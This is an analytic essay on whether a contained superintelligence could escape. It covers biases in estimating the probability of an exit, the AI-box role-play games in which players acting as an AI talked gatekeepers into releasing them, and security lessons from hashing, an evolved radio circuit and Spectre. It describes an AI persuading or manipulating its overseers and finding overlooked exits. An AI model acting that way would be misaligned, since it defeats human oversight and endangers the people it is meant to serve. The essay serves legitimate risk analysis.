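Suppose $A$ covers two possibilities, $B$ and $C$, that can't both be true. The theory holds that $s(A) \le s(B) + s(C)$, so naming the possibilities separately, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, tends to increase their total support.

As an invented example, let "the box has an exit" have a support of 2 and "the box has no exit" a support of 8, so the judged probability of an exit is 0.2. If somebody replaces the first description with four kinds of exit, each with a support of 1.5, the total support for an exit becomes 6. The judged probability rises to $6/14$, or about 0.43, although nobody has learned anything new about the box. Unpacking "the box has no exit" into all the reasons the box might hold would lower the probability again.

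Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed the main predictions. People judged a possibility more probable when the experimenters listed the specific cases it included, and less probable when they listed the cases included in the alternative. The judged probabilities added up to one when there were two possibilities and to more than one when there were more. The excess was larger for judgments of probability than of frequency, so it may help to ask builders how many of a hundred such boxes would have an exit.

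Doctors show the same pattern. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probabilities of two named diagnoses and "none of the above", which they gave 50 per cent on average. The other half saw three more diagnoses by name. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent, although together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". Naming more diagnoses also affected decisions about tests. Among 148 medical students who read about a patient with a fever and a headache, 32 per cent recommended a brain scan when the text mentioned five possible diagnoses, and 20 per cent when it mentioned only sinusitis.

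Later work found that unpacking doesn't always raise the estimate. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found no effect when the named examples were typical of the category, and a lower estimate when they were atypical. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". Support theory in its original form can't explain this. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, also found that people's estimates for all the possibilities sometimes add up to less than one. A proponent who answers "how would it get out?" with a few exotic examples may therefore make an escape seem less likely than if he had given none.

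### Some exit and this exit

Critics often ask for one detailed account of an escape and then judge the whole prediction by it. But a system that gets out by any route has got out, so "some exit works" is at least as probable as the likeliest single exit:

$$P(E_1 \text{ or } E_2 \text{ or} \dots \text{or } E_n) \ge \max_i P(E_i)$$

The chance that at least one exit is open can be far higher than the chance that any particular exit is. Suppose there are twenty possible exits, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being open. The chance that at least one is open is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 per cent. A critic could have good grounds for saying that each exit is probably closed and still be wrong to conclude that the box is probably secure. If the builders then close one exit completely, the chance drops only to about 62 per cent.

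A detailed story is also less probable than a vague one. If an escape needs five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of working if the earlier ones have worked, the whole story has a 33 per cent chance of coming true. A sixth such step lowers that to 26 per cent. So when a critic asks for more detail and then rejects the story as too elaborate, part of the improbability comes from the detail the critic asked for.

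However, the 64 per cent figure assumes that the exits are independent. If all twenty depend on the same piece of software, so that they are open or closed together, the chance that at least one is open is still 5 per cent. The calculation also starts with twenty possible exits that somebody has named and assessed. A proponent who can't name any has to assign the whole probability to exits that nobody has described, and has to justify that probability some other way.

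### The opposite mistake

Long lists can mislead in the other direction. Hill showed 32 people with search-planning experience a map and told them about a deer hunter missing in the woods. Half of them first put the probability that he had left the search area at 19 per cent on average. They then judged five ways he could have left, one at a time, and these estimates added up to 72 per cent on average. When they judged the overall question again, they said 22 per cent. More experienced planners were no better at keeping their separate estimates consistent with their overall one.

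Listing five exits, asking for the probability of each and adding up the answers could inflate the total in the same way. Slovic and colleagues describe an engineer who defends the burial of nuclear waste by explaining why each possible leak is improbable. His audience may leave thinking they hadn't realised so many things could go wrong.

The chance of an exit that nobody has listed is even harder to pin down. Slovic and colleagues quote John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power, who argued in 1976 that reactors are so complex that the chance of a serious error in the safety analysis is much larger than the tiny accident probabilities it produces. The same reasoning applies to AI containment. Suppose the builders calculate a one-in-a-million chance of an exit, but you think there is a 1 per cent chance that they overlooked something serious, and a 10 per cent chance of an exit if they did.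 The possible oversight adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an exit, which is a thousand times their figure.

This is a good argument against claiming one in a million, but it can't be used to work out what to claim instead, because the 1 per cent and the 10 per cent were invented. With 50 and 90 per cent, the remainder is 45 per cent. With 0.1 and 1 per cent, it is one in a hundred thousand. The possibility of exits we haven't thought of doesn't favour any of these figures over the others.

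### What an estimate for unlisted exits could rest on

A record of how often similar things fail avoids the problem because it includes failures from causes that nobody listed. Slovic and colleagues report that engineers typically didn't calculate failure probabilities for new dams, even though about one dam in 300 fails when its reservoir first fills. Someone who knew only that figure would have had a better starting point than the Teton Dam's engineers, who were certain they had solved the dam's problems before it collapsed in 1976. Computer security has a long record of this kind, but nobody has one for containing a superintelligence.

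People, including experts, are often too confident in their estimates. When people give a range that they are 98 per cent sure contains some quantity, the true value falls outside it between 20 and 50 per cent of the time. In another study that Slovic and colleagues describe, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have an even chance of being right, and all seven ranges missed. If builders say they are 98 per cent sure that their list is complete, these results are a reason to discount that figure, but they don't show by how much.

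The most direct evidence would be how often new reviewers find exits that earlier ones missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next, and the same arithmetic can estimate the number of exits. Suppose one reviewer finds ten exits and a second, working separately, finds eight, including four of the first reviewer's ten. The second reviewer seems to find about 40 per cent of the exits, so the estimated total is about twenty. Together they have found fourteen, leaving about six undiscovered. If all eight had been on the first reviewer's list, the estimated total would be ten, with none left.

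This method probably gives too low a number. Some exits are easier to find than others, so two reviewers will tend to find the same easy ones, and their agreement makes the list look more complete than it is. Their agreement is more informative if they have different backgrounds.

When reviewers find nothing at all, there is no overlap to count, but the builders can measure $d$ by planting exits and seeing how many the reviewers find. If they find nine out of ten, that supports a $d$ of 0.9 for exits like the planted ones, which a person was able to think of. If you believe that such exits account for only a quarter of the probability of an exit for a superintelligence, and that reviewers would find none of the rest, then $d$ is about 0.23, and the reviewers' failure lowers your probability of an exit from 0.5 to only about 0.44. You can't check the figure of a quarter by planting more exits.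 Builders could get some evidence about it by having AI systems of increasing ability search the same box and recording how many of the exits they find had been missed by every human reviewer.

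## What did the AI-box role-plays show?

Builders can plant a technical exit in a box and see whether reviewers find it. Testing whether an AI could persuade a person to let it out requires a different method, in which someone tries to change the mind of a person who is sure they would never open the box. Yudkowsky did this in 2002 with a game he called the AI-Box Experiment. One player plays a contained AI and the other plays the gatekeeper. They chat privately by text for at least two hours, and the AI player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to let the AI out.

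The game came out of Yudkowsky's dispute with people who planned to build an AI and keep it contained until it convinced them it was friendly. They were sure it couldn't talk them into releasing it against their will. Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a mailing-list message, that the point of the game was to show they were wrong.

### The rules

Yudkowsky claimed that a mind well above the human level could take over a person's mind through a text-only terminal. His opponents said they couldn't imagine how even a mind like that could talk them out of a decision they had made. Yudkowsky wrote the full rules after the second game to fit these two claims.

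The AI player may lie to and manipulate the gatekeeper without restraint, but may not offer anything real. It can promise any reward within the story, for example, but not $100 after the game. The gatekeeper also has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" doesn't count, and neither does getting them to accept something a real AI could obviously use to escape, such as a blueprint for a nanoscale factory.

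That last rule decided at least one later game. The AI player persuaded the gatekeeper to hand over the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and round-the-clock video from people's phones, and to release nanobots of the AI's design into the atmosphere. The AI player still lost, because the gatekeeper never agreed to let the AI out.

Gatekeepers may resist however they like, including by using bad logic, refusing outright or dropping out of character. But they have to keep talking until the time is up, and they can't destroy the AI before then. A single gatekeeper has sole authority over the release and may not consult friends or demand a committee. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can say that the week has passed.

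The AI player also reports the result of every test in the story. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and in the game the cure works. A reader of *Shut up and do the impossible!* noted that the AI player could also announce that the design papers, safety proofs and source code had all passed inspection. That reader thought he might then open the box, because in the game he would have evidence of the AI's good intentions that no real chat log could give him. According to another reader, the gatekeeper can answer that the AI's creators understood its design better than he does and still chose to put it in a box.

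Both players keep the conversation secret and announce only the outcome, unless they agree to say more.

In another message from the same week, Yudkowsky distinguished the game from ordinary role-playing, where both sides should have a fair chance. He wrote that if the AI's side had turned out to have no chance, that would have been a fair answer to the question. But that result would have applied only to human persuaders, so it would have given his opponents little reassurance. A human win is more informative, because a superintelligence could presumably do whatever a person can do with the same keyboard. That inference holds only if the method would also work on a gatekeeper who believed the danger was real.

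### Yudkowsky's five games

In March 2002 Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell, who would have received $10 for keeping him in. In July he played David McFadzean for $20. The only rules they had agreed on were secrecy and the two-hour minimum, though Yudkowsky says he kept to the AI player's other restrictions. Both men let him out. McFadzean had known about Russell's game and had said it didn't prove anything about himself.

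People then offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out. He thought they were more curious than convinced that a superhuman AI couldn't persuade them, but the money tempted him. After checking that they could afford to lose it, he played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. He wrote that he stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. He also came to doubt that his opponents had really understood what they were consenting to.

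Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on AI risk, was the gatekeeper in the third game, the last that Yudkowsky won. Shulman says he intended to be indifferent to the stakes because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He thinks Yudkowsky couldn't beat anyone who had a real motive outside the game to hold out, whether money or status. He also thinks this win made Yudkowsky overconfident enough to accept the two challenges he lost.

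Yudkowsky proposed a harder version of the game, in which the gatekeeper can end it at any moment by typing "AI DESTROYED" and has told friends that he will do so as soon as it starts. The AI player can say one sentence first. Yudkowsky hadn't played this version, but he gave himself a decent chance of winning if the stakes were huge enough to make him play at all. Shulman replied that he would bet against him.

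The five results fit Shulman's account. The two gatekeepers with $10 or $20 at stake gave in, as did one who was playing for a large sum but says he ignored the money. The other two playing for large sums held out. If the three releases had fallen at random among the five games, the chance of their landing on these three games would have been one in ten. That is only mild support, especially because Shulman grouped the games after he knew who had won.

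Russell Wallace, the fourth gatekeeper and one of the two who held out, gives a different account in the comments on *Shut up and do the impossible!* He wrote that he wouldn't have signed up if the money had mattered more to him than finding out what would happen, and that during the game he was too absorbed to think about the money. He took the question of whether to release the AI seriously throughout, but says he never came close to doing so. If Wallace is right about himself, some people can hold out for two hours without needing a financial reason.

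### Tuxedage, and a game in 2024

Other people on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, also played the game. The player with the longest published record, who uses the name Tuxedage, lost a first game as the AI in January 2013. Tuxedage said afterwards that winning was "ridiculously easy" and set out to prove it. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI. In the same post, Tuxedage tells gatekeepers that they should win by default and that any exception is a statistical anomaly, which is hard to reconcile with "ridiculously easy".

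Tuxedage disliked Yudkowsky's rules because they let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message without reading it, or browse other websites during the game. Tuxedage's own rules forbid both. They may suit the purpose of the exercise better, but they also take away the gatekeeper's easiest way to resist, which is to ignore the AI player.

SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who gave in, had been curious about the game because he couldn't imagine what kind of argument might move him. Asked afterwards whether he stood by the release, he said that after a fair bit of thought he didn't. He wouldn't call it a spur-of-the-moment decision, though, because the mood had lasted quite a while. He said it was more as if Tuxedage had put him into a phase of wanting to let the AI out. A real gatekeeper in that state might recover if the procedure required a wait of a few days, but the game has no such delay.

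In September 2013 Tuxedage reported two losses as the AI. The first was to Alexei, who had complained on the site that it was "not that hard to say no". Alexei paid $300 to play and would have owed $750 if he had lost. He worried that the AI player could invent facts that justified its release, so they agreed that he, as gatekeeper, would decide what was true in the story. If the AI said that 150,000 people died for every day it stayed inside, Alexei could reply that in this world nobody dies. He held out for two and a half hours. He says he came close to losing a couple of times, and believes he would have lost under the original rules.

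The rule change can't explain both defeats, because the second gatekeeper, who stayed anonymous, played under Tuxedage's usual rules and held out for five hours. He had studied Tuxedage's published advice, knew that Tuxedage relied on scripts, and used some deceit of his own to throw the AI player off balance for half the game.

Both sides wrote down their forecasts before these games. Alexei gave Tuxedage a 2 per cent chance of winning, and the anonymous gatekeeper gave less than 1 per cent. Tuxedage's own forecasts were 90 and 85 per cent, which implied a 1.5 per cent chance of losing both games, although the 90 per cent came before the change of rules. Tuxedage lost both. The gatekeepers had predicted the results much better, but they were the ones who changed their minds, and afterwards they put Tuxedage's chance against an average person at 80 and 90 per cent. Alexei wrote that failing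 to think of a persuasive argument had been a terrible way to estimate whether one would persuade him. Incomplete lists of car faults lead people to make the same error.

These testimonies are evidence of how strong the pressure felt, but weaker evidence of how close the gatekeepers came to letting the AI out. Tuxedage raised the concern that people who have paid $300 for an experience like to believe it was worth the money.

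Tuxedage later won another game as the AI and reported an overall record of three wins and three losses. This total seems to include the win as gatekeeper, which would leave two wins in five games as the AI.

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) describes a more recent release. Datawitch, a software engineer, at first dismissed the challenge from a housemate, Ra, because losing seemed impossible. They played from separate rooms for about four hours, with no money at stake. Datawitch had planned simply to refuse if Ra produced a clever argument, but let the AI out anyway, and wrote that "part of me couldn't believe I had actually given in".

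### Six releases and no success rate

Yudkowsky, Tuxedage and Ra got out in six of these eleven games. Players decide for themselves whether to report a game, so this is not an estimate of how often a skilled person can persuade a gatekeeper to let them out. One reader of Datawitch's account wrote that he had won as gatekeeper and wondered how many others had never mentioned a result that everyone would expect. Another reader had beaten a friend "with ease" around 2015.

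As an invented example, suppose people have played 200 games and the gatekeeper released the AI in six of them, or 3 per cent. If all six releases became public but only five of the 194 refusals did, the public record would show six releases in eleven games, or about 55 per cent.

In the original rules, Yudkowsky suggested that players announce each game and its stakes on a public forum before they start. If everyone had done this, anybody could now count the games whose results went unreported. Datawitch and Ra told a few friends in advance but made no public announcement.

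Even a complete count would mix very different games. The players chose each other, changed the rules, and sometimes played for money. Tuxedage accepted the highest bidders, which selects for gatekeepers who are rich, curious or very sure of themselves. An average over all AI players also wouldn't be the right figure for a superintelligence, which would presumably be at least as persuasive as the best of them.

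Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but one genuine release is enough to show that someone who has firmly decided to refuse can still be talked out of it. A less confident gatekeeper might put the risk of release at 1 per cent, as Tuxedage's opponents roughly did. At that rate, it would take about 600 games to produce six releases. People may have played many more games than they reported, but 600 is a lot for a game that several players describe as exhausting.

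Some people think even a low success rate would be bad enough. If a system has a 1 per cent chance of talking the gatekeeper into switching off the other safeguards, improving those safeguards cannot make the box more than 99 per cent secure. With a hundred independent attempts, the system would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Shulman argues that operators can make such attempts less likely. A prisoner who faced death for a failed escape would usually not try at odds of a hundred to one, and designers might build a system that wouldn't either. With the invented values used earlier, 100 for getting out, 0 for getting caught and 10 for staying put, a 1 per cent chance is far too small to be worth taking. But if staying inside is bad enough, almost any chance is worth taking. People have fled North Korean prison camps at odds that may have been close to a hundred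 to one.

### Would a real guard give in?

A reader of Datawitch's account objected that prisoners and prison staff play something like this game "a million times a day", and that the prisoners nearly always lose. If talking worked, prisoners would escape often. Another reader doubted that escapes were so rare and mentioned several, including two from the same Pennsylvania jail within a year and two by patients who slipped away from their escorts at hospitals. But these people ran or climbed, and as far as the reader described, none of them had persuaded a guard to unlock the door.

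The objection is a good reason not to treat the role-plays as a forecast of how guards behave. A guard who frees a prisoner may lose a job and go to jail, while the gatekeepers in the games risked at most some money and embarrassment. The record of prisons therefore supports Shulman's view that human persuaders rarely beat people with a real motive to refuse. It is much weaker evidence about a persuader far better than any human, because prisoners are roughly as clever as their guards, and the prediction is about an AI that is much more capable than its guards.

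Several rules also make the AI player's job easier than a real system's would be. Real operators could end a conversation that alarmed them, take a day to decide or ask a colleague. They would check a cancer cure themselves instead of taking the AI's word that it worked. If several people were in charge, the system would have to persuade more of them. The gatekeeper in the game also knows that the AI is played by a person and that letting it out is harmless. One critic asked how letting Ra out could show anything about what Datawitch would do with a real and probably hostile superintelligence.

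Datawitch answered that the challenge was also much easier for the gatekeeper. Datawitch had to hold out for only two hours, whereas a real gatekeeper would do it as a full-time job. Ra could win only if Datawitch agreed, but a real system might copy itself onto another computer without permission. Above all, Ra wasn't superintelligent. Datawitch thought that wins under these conditions were at least weak evidence that a superintelligence could get out, but admitted that the differences that made the challenge easier for the gatekeeper might not cancel out those that made it harder.

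"Weak evidence" seems right. The handicaps Datawitch lists all make the AI player's task harder, which suggests that a better persuader with more time would succeed more often. But they don't settle whether gatekeepers gave in because nothing terrible would follow. If that was the reason, a more capable player might win every game and still fail against someone who expected a catastrophe.

A few readers have offered a bet with real stakes. One commenter on Datawitch's post proposed to act as gatekeeper and put up at least $10,000 against an AI player's $1,000. At those odds, an AI player with more than about a 9 per cent chance of winning would profit on average. The commenter predicted that nobody would accept. One person considered the bet but declined because he expected to lose. He thought a winning approach might look like an investment pitch, since that is how people usually persuade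 strangers to hand over that much money.

### The case for secret logs

When Yudkowsky was asked in July 2002 whether he would release the conversations, he refused because he expected people to read them and say they wouldn't have been convinced. He argued that people would find it harder to convince themselves that it couldn't happen to them if they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper.

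This argument has some merit. An AI player chooses an approach to suit one person, so a log shows what worked on that person. A reader who finds the approach feeble learns that it wouldn't have worked on him, but he may wrongly conclude that no approach would. Privacy also changes what people are willing to say. Datawitch, who kept the secrecy rule by default, later defended it by arguing that the conversation would have gone differently if either player had expected strangers to read it. A gatekeeper who knew the log would appear online would have a strong reason to refuse, to avoid becoming known as the one who gave in.

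Secrecy has a high cost, though, because it hides the very facts that would tell us whether a result carries over to a real system. Ron Garret, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, said he thought collusion the likeliest explanation. The AI player could send the gatekeeper $500 and promise another $500 for announcing a release. Yudkowsky's later games count against this, since a man whose wins were fixed would have had little reason to accept large challenges and lose them. Yudkowsky also says that he used no bribe and no clever trick, and "just did it the hard way". (Garret later tried playing the AI himself. He lost.)

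Several readers suggested a subtler way for the AI player to win, without anyone lying. The player could point out that a release would make the public take the danger of AI more seriously, so a gatekeeper who cares about the danger ought to release the AI. At least one reader said this would probably have worked on him. Players disagree about whether the rules allow it. The AI player may not offer "real-world considerations", but pointing to a consequence that exists anyway is arguably not an offer. Wallace said that his game involved no unfair tricks and kept to the spirit of the rules, but he was a gatekeeper who held out. If this argument produced some of the releases, those releases are not evidence about containment, because no actual boxed AI could use it.

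A trusted third party could also have read each log, without publishing it, and answered a few questions, such as whether the AI player had offered a bribe and whether the gatekeeper had given in to help publicise the risk. Tuxedage's games had a partial check of this kind. One person read the SoundLogic log, and Alexei read the anonymous gatekeeper's. Both confirmed that the players had followed the rules, but neither said what had made the gatekeeper give in or nearly give in.

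Secrecy also keeps future gatekeepers from preparing. Another commenter told Garret that if a method stops working once people know about it, every AI researcher should hear about it. The usual reply is that people who learn to resist one method will feel safe from all the others. Tuxedage's defeat by the anonymous gatekeeper offers a little evidence here. The gatekeeper recognised the main line of attack just in time and thinks he might well have lost without Tuxedage's published hints, so "I would have resisted that" may be partly true of people who have read about a method beforehand. He didn't become complacent either, since he ended up more worried about persuasion than when he started.

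It is also unclear whether secrecy has done what Yudkowsky wanted. When one pair of players published a log, a reader said it made an escape seem far more plausible to him than being told someone had won and wouldn't say how. Hal Finney, another early participant in these discussions, had suggested a partial alternative in which outsiders would question the gatekeeper in public before the game. They could then judge how firmly he was committed, even if they never saw what changed his mind.

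### Persuading a donor and persuading a guard

Yudkowsky had to play the AI in 2002 because no machine could hold the conversation. Researchers can now measure directly how persuasive machines are. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

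This supports the role-plays' assumption that an AI could be more persuasive than the people who played one. The donations also answer part of Shulman's objection, because donors give something up. But donors usually haven't decided beforehand to refuse, and giving to charity breaks no rule. People in a debate audience give up even less by changing their minds. The gatekeeper has decided beforehand to refuse, knows that the speaker wants to get out, and has been warned that it may lie.

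You also can't infer from a higher average how the most resistant people will respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a canvasser persuades 5 people in 100 to donate and an AI persuades 15. The AI is three times as effective, but 85 people still refuse. The increase makes no difference if the gatekeeper is one of those 85, but it matters a great deal if the AI talks to many employees over several years and needs to persuade only one.

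Researchers could make the role-plays more realistic by having a current model play the AI and paying randomly chosen gatekeepers well for refusing to release it. They would need to announce every game in advance and have an independent person read the logs. They could then compare the model's results with those of human players and see whether gatekeepers stop releasing the AI as the payment rises. The gatekeepers still wouldn't fear a real catastrophe, because no ethical experiment can create that fear.

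However, a contained system might never need to ask to be released. It could ask an operator for something small and permitted, as the AI player who obtained the hospital databases did. Such a request is more like asking for a donation than asking for release, so the evidence from donors may apply to it more directly. A reader of Datawitch's account noted that AI companies still have people who read a model's output and decide whether the model is fit to release. These employees are somewhat like gatekeepers, but approving a model is an ordinary part of their job, and their employer usually hopes they will approve it.

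## Does experience in computer security support the prediction?

Apart from the gatekeeper, a box is mostly software and hardware, and people have been breaking into both for decades. Security specialists have come to expect a new system to have some flaw its makers never thought of, even though they can't say what the flaw will be. Proponents of the escape prediction think we should expect the same of a box containing a superintelligence.

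### Blocking attacks and removing assumptions

Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, gives a small example of how security specialists think. He and a friend opened an ant farm and found a card they could send to the company to get ants by post. The friend was surprised that ants could be posted. Schneier, a cryptographer, found it more interesting that the company would send live ants to anyone whose address you wrote on the card. He argues that good engineers think about how to make things work, while people with the security mindset think about how to make them fail.

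Several of his readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader replied that engineers mostly consider unintended failures, such as a flood that softens the soil under a building, while security specialists consider deliberate ones. He added that engineers' warnings are often more useful, because accidents are much more common than attacks. That is true of most buildings, but people would build a box for a superintelligence mainly because they feared what it might do deliberately.

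In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue MIRI published in 2017, Yudkowsky divides security skill into two parts. The easier part, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking each one. The harder part is identifying the assumptions a system's safety rests on and removing as many as possible. He says only people who can do both have a "security mindset."

His main example is a file of passwords. A computer has to check the passwords that people type, so a programmer might store them all in a file. An ordinarily paranoid programmer imagines an intruder reading the file and moves it to a specially protected part of the disk. She might also encrypt it and hide the key somewhere else. But the computer must still be able to decrypt the file, and an intruder might find a way to make it do so. (Hiding more keys in more places adds little, because a single flaw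 may expose them all.)

Someone with the security mindset would put each password through a one-way hash, a function that is easy to compute but that nobody knows how to reverse in practice, and store only the result. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored one. An intruder who reads the whole file still has nothing that the computer would accept as a password.

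The programmer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the file, but he still has to assume that the hash is one-way, that users haven't chosen "password" as their password, and that nobody can copy a password from the computer's memory while it is being checked. Yudkowsky's professional would therefore protect the file as a second line of defence.

The dialogue applies the same idea to AI. Suppose operators watch a system as it improves itself and plan to press a button if it improves too fast. They are assuming they can react in time. If the system instead pauses after a fixed amount of improvement and waits for their approval, they don't need that assumption, whether the improvement took a month or a millisecond. Such a pause would weaken the third premise of the escape argument, that the system can get out before its operators stop it, as long as the system can't get round the pause.

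### A search that gets warmer

Yudkowsky also explains with numbers why attackers find flaws that testing misses. Imagine a program that takes one kilobyte of input at a time. A kilobyte is about 8,000 binary digits, so there are $2^{8000}$ possible inputs, or about $10^{2400}$. Suppose that $10^{100}$ of them make the program do something its designer didn't intend. If the program had received a billion random inputs a second since the Big Bang, it would have received about $4 \times 10^{26}$ by now, and the expected number of bad ones among them would be

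$$4 \times 10^{26} \times \frac{10^{100}}{10^{2400}} = 4 \times 10^{-2274}$$

Random testing would never reveal the problem, but an intelligent attacker might find one of the bad inputs by using his understanding of the program to choose what to try.

A combination lock shows how this is possible. Suppose the lock has 8,000 switches, each either up or down, and opens for only one setting. Trying settings at random is hopeless. But if each switch clicks faintly when you move it to the correct position, you can set the switches one at a time and open the lock in at most 16,000 moves. Attackers get similar hints from a program's source code, its error messages and the way it crashes.

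With a good hash function, two passwords that differ by one letter have hashes that look unrelated, so an attacker can't tell a near miss from any other miss. If the password is long and random, a clever attacker does no better than a stupid one unless he can find a flaw in the function or a way around it. A huge number of possibilities therefore protects a system only when failed guesses don't help an attacker find better ones.

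Yudkowsky acknowledges that if a system "literally has no misbehavior modes at all", it doesn't matter whether the attacker is smarter than the designer, because "it's not an arm-wrestling contest". In the example, this means replacing $10^{100}$ with zero, so a superintelligence could search the inputs forever and find nothing. The prediction therefore depends on the second premise, that an exit exists, and experience in security supports it only if real boxes are likely to have bad inputs.

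Experience with ordinary software supports the prediction. The largest software companies employ many excellent engineers and still publish fixes for newly found flaws every month. People have mathematically proved that a few programs meet a specification, but an ordinary box used to contain an AI would also include a lot of software without such a proof.

However, a flaw doesn't necessarily give an attacker a way out, because most bad inputs might only crash the program, which gives the attacker no influence. The dialogue's answer is that attackers can combine failures that look harmless, and it quotes an example from the blog Freedom to Tinker. Companies that didn't want customers to answer their emails used to send them from made-up addresses at donotreply.com. They must have known they didn't own that domain, and presumably thought any replies would go nowhere. Then somebody registered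 it and began receiving the replies, along with returned messages containing bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

### Why it is hard to know that a system is secure

To show that you can build a bridge, you need one design that stands up. To show that you can secure a computer, you need a design against which every attack fails. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares this with a distinction in mathematical logic, which we can write as

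$$\exists d\; \text{Stands}(d) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \exists d\; \forall a\; \text{Fails}(a, d)$$

where $d$ is a design and $a$ is an attack. The word "every" makes a secure design harder to find, and also makes it harder to know that you have found one. If ten thousand attacks have failed, the next one might still succeed.

A bridge also has to survive many different conditions, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks in the formulas. But a bridge that holds forty tonnes will normally hold thirty, so engineers can test the heaviest load and infer that the bridge will hold lighter ones. We can't rank attacks on a single scale like this. A system that survives a sophisticated attack on its encryption may still fail when someone phones an employee and pretends to be from the IT department.

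Arbital limits "every attack" to the attacks that the opponent can think of. This makes security achievable, since a bank only has to stop attacks that human criminals can devise. It also means that a design can be secure against humans but not against a superintelligence, and that even a perfect record against humans wouldn't show whether it is secure against a superintelligence.

Designers are poor judges of their own systems. Philip Zimmermann, who later invented the encryption program PGP, devised a cipher as a student in the early 1970s and believed that no intelligence agency could break it. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks as a simple homework exercise in code-breaking. In a more serious case, the makers of the German Enigma machine added a reflector, which sent each letter back through the machine's wheels to scramble it again. As a side effect, the machine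 could never encode a letter as itself, which greatly helped codebreakers.

Cryptographers responded to such failures by assuming that a new scheme is insecure until it has survived years of attack by other experts. Some schemes have survived, including the encryption method RSA, which depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of very large numbers. Nobody has published a fast way to do this on an ordinary computer, but a large enough quantum computer could do it, so RSA's security still depends on what kind of computer the attacker has.

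A box for a superintelligence would be a new scheme, so its builders' confidence would be weak evidence that it was secure. They also couldn't fully test it the way cryptographers test new schemes. They could invite the best human experts to attack the box for ten years, but the first superintelligent attacker would be the system they put inside it.

### The circuit that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which a computer designed electronic circuits by a process like evolution. It assembled each candidate circuit on a real board, using ten transistors connected by programmable switches, and scored the output. It then bred new circuits from the ones that scored best. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, in this case at 25,000 cycles a second. Engineers normally use a capacitor to set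 an oscillator's timing, but the experiment provided none.

Ten of the twenty runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. The board's metal tracks acted as an aerial, and these circuits amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Each measurement lasted two thousandths of a second, and the signals were steady enough over that time to earn a high score.

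Some circuits in earlier experiments worked only while an oscilloscope was connected to them, because the oscilloscope had become part of the circuit. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Layzell's computer simulations of the circuits didn't oscillate, even though they included all the stray electrical effects he expected to find.

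These results show that a list of a system's inputs can be incomplete even when the system has only ten transistors. Nobody had listed radio as an input, and the search that found it contained no information about radio. This supports the idea that a rich domain can surprise people even when the process searching it is much less intelligent than they are.

But the circuits did not escape from anything, because nobody had tried to keep radio signals out, for example with a metal enclosure. The experimenters had deliberately dropped the usual rules of circuit design so that evolution could exploit odd physical effects. They also chose to reward any strong output, even noise, because a working oscillator was so unlikely to appear by chance. The search could rewire the hardware and received a score after every attempt, so it could tell when it was getting closer. An AI can't normally rewire its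 own chips, and the people containing it would be unlikely to score its escape attempts. The circuits also only received signals, whereas a contained system would have to affect something outside.

Bird and Layzell argue that this could hardly have happened in a simulation, because a simulated circuit can interact with its surroundings only in ways the programmer has included. If nobody simulates radio waves, no circuit can evolve to detect them. Containing an AI as pure software might not give the same protection, because the software still runs on a physical processor, which may have effects that the programmers left out of their model.

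### A flaw in billions of processors

In *Spectre Attacks* (2018), Kocher, Genkin and colleagues reported effects of this kind. A processor sometimes has to wait hundreds of clock cycles for data to arrive from memory. To save time, it guesses which instructions will come next and starts carrying them out. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results and goes back to where it was. This leaves the program's official state as if the mistake had never happened, so people had assumed that these mistakes didn't matter for security.

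But the discarded work changes which data is in the processor's cache, a small, fast store, and this affects how long later operations take. Kocher and colleagues showed that a program could use these timing differences to work out data it should not have been able to read. They demonstrated the flaw on Intel, AMD and ARM-based processors, and wrote that billions of devices used vulnerable chips. One of the affected Intel designs had been on sale since 2012. The flaw undermined many protections that people had regarded as separate, including the isolation between programs on the same computer and the sandbox in which a browser runs code from websites.

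If a builder had asked experts in 2015 whether a processor would keep two programs apart, most would have said yes. They would have had good reason to, because many capable people had looked for flaws in processors and had published others. The chance $d$ that such a search would find this particular flaw was evidently low. Once researchers knew where to look, they found many more, describing new variants in most of the next five years. Some of these got past the defences against earlier ones.

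Spectre was an exit on nobody's list, but it isn't an example of strong uncontainability. Researchers had already published ways to extract secrets from cache timing and from the part of the processor that guesses what a program will do next. One of them would probably have understood Spectre if shown it in 2015. Human researchers found it, and a team at Google discovered it independently at about the same time. Spectre therefore shows that people overlook exits they can understand, and a superintelligence wouldn't need a mind beyond our comprehension to find one of those.

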